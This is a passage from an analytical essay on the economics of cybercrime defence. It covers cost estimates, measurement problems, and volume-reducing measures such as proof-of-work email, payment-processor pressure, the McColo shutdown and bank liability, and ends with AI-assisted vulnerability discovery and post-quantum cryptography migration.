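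A total of losses also leaves out what everyone spends to prevent them. In 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated what criminals take from what victims lose, what crime costs society indirectly and what people spend on defence. Some of their yearly worldwide estimates were:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bank fraud through phishing | $320m |
| Fake antivirus software | $97m |
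| Banks' technical defences | $1bn |
| Real antivirus software | $3.4bn |
| Companies' general defences | $10bn |
| Cleaning up users' infected computers | $10bn |
| Law enforcement | $400m |

Several of these numbers are little more than educated guesses, and Anderson and colleagues refused to add them up because they feared people would quote the total without the warnings. They still concluded that the indirect and defence costs of new kinds of cybercrime were at least ten times what the criminals earned. By contrast, ordinary crime in Canada cost victims $47 billion in 2003, more than the $10 billion spent on defences and the $13 billion spent on the justice system combined.

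Their most extreme example is a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, defenders spent more than $120 for each dollar it earned. Rao and Reiley found a similar ratio, 100 to 1, for spam as a whole.

When Anderson and colleagues repeated the study in 2019, the overall pattern was the same. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, and defence cost tens of dollars. In a talk about both studies, Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, gave figures of about 10 cents and $100. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, much like the British card fraud figures for later years.

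Anderson and colleagues concluded that we should spend less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. The ratio of security spending to losses does not establish this by itself, because losses may be small thanks to the defences. If a company spends $100 on security and loses $1, it may be wasting money, or it may have prevented a loss of $500. Whether it should spend less depends on how much loss the last dollar prevented. Their case is stronger where a few gangs commit much of the crime, since arresting one gang protects all its potential victims, while antivirus software protects only the computer that runs it.

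Judging by newer figures, fraud may no longer fit the old pattern. Excluding complaints from abroad, the FBI's loss total for 2025 is about $56 per American resident. That is as large as the "tens of dollars" that defence cost per person in 2019. However, defence spending has probably grown since then, and the two figures cover different crimes.

Attacks on computers still seem to fit this pattern. Reported losses in the FBI's five cyber threat categories come to only about $1.50 per resident. In the ransomware data, the average recovery cost is about 12 times the median payment, though this compares an average with a median from a different sample. If Bank of America's 1,000 patching contractors each cost $150,000 a year, that one bank is paying them almost five times the total ransomware losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's ransomware figure is much too low, but the contractors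 are also a small part of what companies spend on defense.

### Telling a shifted balance from higher volume

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Complaints and claims count only successes, so a doubling could come from either factor, or from neither. Suppose the police received 500 reports of break-ins last year and 1,000 this year. At least four explanations fit:

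| | Companies online | Attempts per company | Success per attempt | Break-ins | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Balance shifts to attackers | 10,000 | 10 | 2% | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Same balance, higher volume | 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Larger internet | 20,000 | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| More reporting | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

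Dividing incidents by the number of companies, as Jardine recommends, would show when a rise comes from a larger internet. Insurance claims per policy would too, and they would be less sensitive to reporting, since policyholders have a financial reason to claim. But neither measure would distinguish a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders from a higher volume of attacks, because in both cases a company's yearly risk of at least one break-in rises from about 10% to about 18%.

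Only a count of failed attempts can separate a change in the number of attacks from a change in their success rate. British banks' figures on prevented fraud come closest to such a count. For most other attacks, the count of failures depends on what the defender's software detects, so better detection looks like more attempts and a lower success rate. Researchers could avoid this problem by running decoy computers and mailboxes with the same settings for years and counting the attacks they receive. To measure the balance between attackers and defenders, they could regularly test real companies with the attacks that criminals currently use.

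They would also have to compare companies of the same size with the same protection. Otherwise, new attempts on harder targets could lower the average success rate and hide a shift in attackers' favour.

To attribute a change to AI, researchers would need to know which attacks used it, or at least compare crimes that AI makes much easier with crimes that it hardly affects. If complaints about both kinds rise equally, AI is probably not the main cause. A rise in the FBI's AI category next year would be weak evidence that AI is increasing crime, because people are becoming more likely to mention AI in their complaints.

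## Measures that lower volume

Most security measures aim to make each attack less likely to succeed, but they can leave the number of attacks almost unchanged or raise it, as when a tighter filter leads a spammer to send more messages. Other measures make attacking less worthwhile, such as by raising the price of an attempt or shrinking the reward.

Suppose an attacker and a defender compete for $100 under the ratio formula, with m = 1 and a unit cost of $1. The table changes one thing at a time:

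| Change | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 25 | $50 |
| Defender's effort becomes twice as effective | 33% | 22 | 22 | $44 |
| Attacker's unit cost doubles | 33% | 11 | 22 | $44 |
| Attacker's prize halves | 33% | 11 | 22 | $33 |
| Decisiveness (m) halves | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | $25 |

In this example, a better defence, a higher price for attacking and a smaller prize for the attacker all improve the defender's odds by the same amount. But the better defence reduces the attacker's effort by only a ninth, while each of the other two reduces it by more than half. Lower decisiveness halves both sides' effort without changing the odds.

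### Postage for email

Spam is profitable partly because sending a message costs almost nothing. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending an email, an idea known as proof of work. The puzzle takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. Somebody who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who sends millions would need many more computers.

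Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They assumed a spammer would buy computers that each cost about $1 a day to run. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and could afford to do so again. At that price, a computer sending 2,000 messages a day would cover its own cost and a modest wage for the spammer. To keep each computer below that number, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

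Spammers who hijack other people's computers don't pay for them, so Laurie and Clayton also calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to limit a spammer with a million stolen machines. They wanted to keep spam to no more than 1% of wanted mail, or about 250 million spam messages a day. Each stolen machine could then send only 250 a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds. But the average computer sent about 60 wanted emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and solving the puzzles for those would take it nearly six hours.

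Requiring proof of work for every email would hurt many people more than the average suggests. Spammers can compute proofs all night on hijacked machines, while many customers switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail. In records from a British internet provider, a limit of 11 emails an hour would have delayed 13% of customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the requirement was not viable. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

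Camp and Liu tried to make the puzzles workable against spam by combining them with a record of each computer's past behaviour. A new sender is very likely to be a spammer, so a system can demand more work from newcomers than from computers with a good record. This spares many honest users, but a spammer who hijacks a computer with a good record also gets the easier puzzles.

*Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018) quotes a 2018 email in which Clayton repeated the objection. Clayton argued that spam was lucrative enough for spammers to buy computers, so the puzzles would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam". Stopping that spam would still be useful if the aim is to reduce volume. The Storm pharmacy campaign earned less than $8 per million messages, while solving 43-second puzzles on purchased computers would cost about $500 per million.

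Proof of work would do much less against personalised phishing than against bulk advertising. An AI-written personal message cost about 3 cents in the study by Czybik and colleagues. A 43-second puzzle, enough to wipe out bulk advertising, would add a twentieth of a cent to that, or less than 2%. The puzzles also have to get harder as computers get faster, which penalises people with old phones.

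### Deposits and identity checks for bug reports

A project that receives too many false bug reports could ask for a deposit with each one and return it if the report is real. Unlike postage, a deposit costs little for people whose reports are usually right.

Suppose a project pays $1,100 for each real flaw, about what curl used to pay, and an AI-written report costs $1 to produce. Sending the report is worthwhile even if the chance that it's real is only 1 in 1,000. If the sender loses a $50 deposit when the report is false, that chance must be more than 4%. A careful researcher who is right half the time still expects to make $525 per report before expenses.

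The deposit could also put off people with something important to report. A volunteer who stumbles on a flaw in a project that pays no bounty would have to risk $50 with no chance of a reward, and might publish the flaw or forget about it instead. Refunds would also cause disputes. Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl were ordinary bugs, so the project would have to decide whether to refund the deposit for a useful report with the wrong label. A deposit also does nothing about an overload of true reports, which became a large part of curl's problem in 2026.

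Identity checks that allow only one account per person would make it harder to return after a ban. Curl found that people it banned could open new accounts, and Bugcrowd suspected security firms of using fake accounts. But AI makes it easier to forge the documents these checks rely on, and some honest researchers need to stay anonymous because their employer or government might punish them.

The closest evidence that raising the price of submitting a report would lower volume comes from curl, where fake reports nearly disappeared after the bug bounty ended. But that change removed the reward for reporting and did not raise the price of submitting a report.

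### Cutting off the money

Most spam filtering leaves the value of a sale unchanged. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a way to reduce that value by tracing everything a spammer needs to make money from an email. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the businesses behind the websites, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

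Payment processing was the bottleneck for spammers. Three banks handled the money for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A single company had also registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but spammers could replace services like that cheaply. A new address could cost less than $1, and criminals sold access to a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10. But a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks by a bank, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers.

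Levchenko and colleagues proposed that Western banks refuse to send card payments for certain goods to banks that served spammers. In a related approach, brand owners bought counterfeit goods, identified the seller's bank from the payment and complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effects on 40 sales programmes over two years.

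Sales of pirated software collapsed after Microsoft began complaining in November 2011. Within weeks, sellers were announcing that banks had frozen their accounts. According to slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, 90% of the programmes shut down. Krebs on Security quotes Savage crediting one software company, which pursued every bank that handled the researchers' test purchases of its products. Two programmes kept their bank accounts by removing the complaining company's products, but they continued to sell pirated software from other companies.

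Pharmacies adapted better. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, so that the brand's owner had no clear grounds to complain. Others mislabeled their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with correct labels fell from about 90% in 2010 to about 30% in the last two months of the study.

These tricks were expensive because banks often kept part of a seller's revenue as security, and a programme that lost its account could lose more than $1 million. Some pharmacies tried to exclude undercover buyers by asking new customers for photo identification. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. This defence drove customers away, whereas rewording a spam message to evade a filter requires nothing of them.

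McCoy and colleagues also compared what happened after payment accounts stopped working, with and without a complaint:

| Researchers' next purchase | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but overall they hardly increased the share of cases in which purchases stopped. For software, that share was 38% after a complaint and 18% without one, though the first figure is based on only 16 accounts. For pharmacies, the share was slightly lower after complaints. Persistent pressure on a whole trade therefore seems to work much better than occasionally closing individual accounts.

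McCoy and colleagues measured accounts and sales, so their study doesn't show how much spam people stopped sending. The method also depends on payments that somebody can refuse. By 2012, attempts to sell pirated software for Bitcoin had by all accounts failed, because customers wanted to pay by card. In 2025, complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI.

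Cheaper attacks also offset a partial cut in attackers' gains. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt by 90%, the gain would also have to fall by 90% to keep the same attempts unprofitable. Blocking nearly all payments to attackers could achieve that, but making payments 20% more difficult could not.

### The McColo shutdown

Defenders can also take away the equipment attackers rely on. McColo was a Californian company that hosted the computers controlling several large botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers may still have been running, but they no longer received instructions to send spam.

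Reports of the drop in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. Spamhaus suggests that the low figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found evidence for this at a British internet provider, where the number of emails rejected because of a blocklist fell by more than the total volume of spam. A mail company that relied on blocklists might therefore have noticed little improvement in its users' inboxes.

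The effect was temporary. McColo found another connection for a few hours, during which its botnets sent spam again. After it went offline for good, spam began rising within two weeks and took four months to regain its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). eWeek reports that Google dated the full recovery to late March 2009, while the security company MessageLabs dated it to February. Google also saw signs that botnet operators were changing their methods to survive another shutdown.

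Spammers eventually replace what they lose, but four months of less spam is still worth having. Two companies caused the shutdown by ending their contracts with one customer. If spam volume fell by 60%, stayed at that level for two weeks and then rose steadily until it had recovered after four months, the shutdown prevented about 40 days' worth of spam.

Shutdowns do more good when the attackers' equipment is slow to replace. AI could help attackers rebuild faster, for instance by writing new control software or finding new computers to hijack. It would do less to speed up a bank's checks on a new merchant.

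### Making a small lead worth less

Stock exchanges could reduce decisiveness because they write the rules of the race. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price.

Under the present rules, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than everyone else can win every race. With an auction every tenth of a second, that lead matters only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, which happens about one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, slower traders can also cancel outdated offers in time. When several firms want to buy the same share, the highest bidder gets it.

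The case for batch auctions rests on a model and on the measured cost of the races. Traders would have to wait a fraction of a second, which few investors would mind. A bigger obstacle is that exchanges have a financial reason to keep the races going, because they sell fast connections to the firms that race. If only one exchange changed its rules, it might also lose business to others.

Banks can make speed less valuable to attackers by holding a large payment to a new recipient until the next day. This gives a victim time to talk to somebody and the bank time to investigate, though it also delays honest customers, such as people buying a car. Bug bounty programmes could likewise split a reward among everyone who reports the same flaw within a week. Researchers would then have less reason to send unchecked reports to be first, although some might submit copies under several names to claim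 a larger share.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Liability rules give defenders more to lose. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts, which it didn't have when only the victim lost money.

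In the card fraud example, a bank that bears the whole £132 loss stops any payment with more than a 1.5% chance of fraud. If it bore only half the loss, it would stop only those above 3%. A bank with greater liability catches more fraud, but it also stops more honest customers' payments unless it has to pay for those mistakes as well.

In the ratio formula, making the defender pay for more of the loss improves its odds but may not reduce the number of attempts. Suppose a scammer stands to gain $100 and the bank bears half of the resulting loss. The bank spends $11 on defence, the scammer spends $22, and the scammer wins two thirds of the time. If the bank bears the whole loss, both spend $25 and the scammer wins half the time. The scammer spends slightly more because the contest is closer. Raising the bank's share of the loss further reduces the scammer's effort only once the bank has more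 at stake than the scammer.

British results so far loosely fit that prediction. Cases of authorised fraud were 25% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so the refund rule has not stopped scams from growing, though they might have grown faster without it. Victims who expect a refund are also more likely to report a scam, which would raise the count even if the number of scams stayed the same.

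An older liability rule for cards worked better. Card networks made shops that did not use chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud that a reader would have prevented. The rule encouraged shops to install a device known to work, whereas no comparable device stops people from believing scammers. Counterfeit fraud fell as chips spread, though criminals moved to online purchases.

Critics of refunds worry that customers will become careless or pretend to be victims. Britain's rule therefore lets banks refuse claims that are dishonest or come from grossly negligent customers. A more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't make social media platforms pay, even though many scams begin there. Banks can detect a suspicious payment, but a platform could remove the scam advertisement before anyone sees it.

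### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives defenders the first chance to search for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations initially used Claude Mythos Preview to examine their own software and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic has also searched open-source software and reported some of its findings to the maintainers.

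A head start works only if defenders repair the flaws they find before attackers get similar tools. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in a company's software on the first day, the company can fix 100 a month, and attackers catch up after six months. By then the company will have fixed 600 flaws and have 400 left. Finding the flaws ten times faster would not help, but doubling the company's repair capacity would let it fix all of them in five months.

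Anthropic's public record of its open-source work suggests that repair is far behind:

| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over those two months, Anthropic added almost 800 findings for every fix it recorded.

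The record almost certainly understates the number of repairs. Anthropic is credited in 442 CVEs, about twice the number of recorded fixes, and a CVE usually comes with a patch. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly fixed many more flaws in their own products. Even so, most of the open-source findings probably still need checking or repair.

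Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. This could mean that the patches arrived in time, or that attackers would never have used most of these flaws. Finding out would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that Anthropic did not report.

Organisations outside the project may end up worse off than if nobody had a head start. Attackers can learn from the partners' patches and may turn to companies that never had access to the model.

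Anthropic could help more defenders by admitting more organisations, but each one gives attackers another possible way to get access. If each organisation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Giving less trusted users a less capable tool reduces that risk but helps them less.

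*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can easily speed up finding flaws and deceiving people, while repairs require several teams to coordinate without breaking anything. The review describes restricting access to models as a way to gain time, but questions whether restrictions can last as similar models spread around the world. Over the longer term, it says continuous AI-driven defence could favour defenders, because they can see their own systems better than attackers can.

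The same problem is harder in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

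A small patch cannot fix a weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic method, so organisations have to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had endorsed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A hospital with old equipment may not be able to switch nearly as fast. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

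Attackers who can't copy a secret discovery can still try to make it themselves. The two companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to protect themselves. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks could become vulnerable within days or weeks. Defenders who don't know which methods are weak cannot easily decide which systems to replace first.

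They also have to trust that the replacements are safe. Anthropic recently published separate research that found theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms. Johnson reports that the weaknesses do not seem serious enough to justify abandoning either algorithm, and that the NSA has announced no plan to stop using the one it has chosen. Still, the findings give organisations a reason to build systems whose cryptography they can change again without replacing everything else.

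### Sharing warnings about attacks

A shared warning makes an attack method harder to reuse. Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 devising a trick that would work on 100 companies and bring in $50 from each, or $5,000 in total. If the first five victims warn the other 95 in time, the trick earns only $250, less than it cost to devise. Sharing warnings can therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as their chance of success.

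Victims have little reason to warn other companies, because their own losses have already happened. Suppose a victim would spend $200 in staff time preparing a warning that would save other companies $4,750. Companies as a group would gain $4,550, but the victim would lose $200. It may also have to admit the break-in to its customers, and some of the companies it helps may be competitors. Bono's model also predicts that companies will share too little, for the same reason.

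The National Academies review says that better sharing will need new incentives and ways to coordinate, though it makes no formal recommendations. It suggests that AI could combine reports from many organisations and pass on the useful parts. It also notes that the early internet became safer partly through reporting requirements and insurance. To increase sharing, a law could require companies to report certain attacks, or an insurer could charge less to customers who share warnings, since each warning may prevent claims from its other customers.

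More sharing could also produce more noise. If 100 companies each send ten warnings a day to all the others, every company receives 990. AI can sort them, but a false warning that reaches everyone could make 100 companies block the same harmless website. Attackers could send false warnings deliberately. A sharing group therefore needs to check who sent a warning and what they found before passing it on, but if the check takes a day, the warning may arrive too late.

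Companies also have to share information that attackers can't easily make obsolete. A list of addresses that sent phishing messages is of little use if AI lets the sender use a new address for every victim. A description of how the scam works, such as a fake supplier asking for payment to a new account, stays useful longer because the scammer has to invent a new story to get around it.
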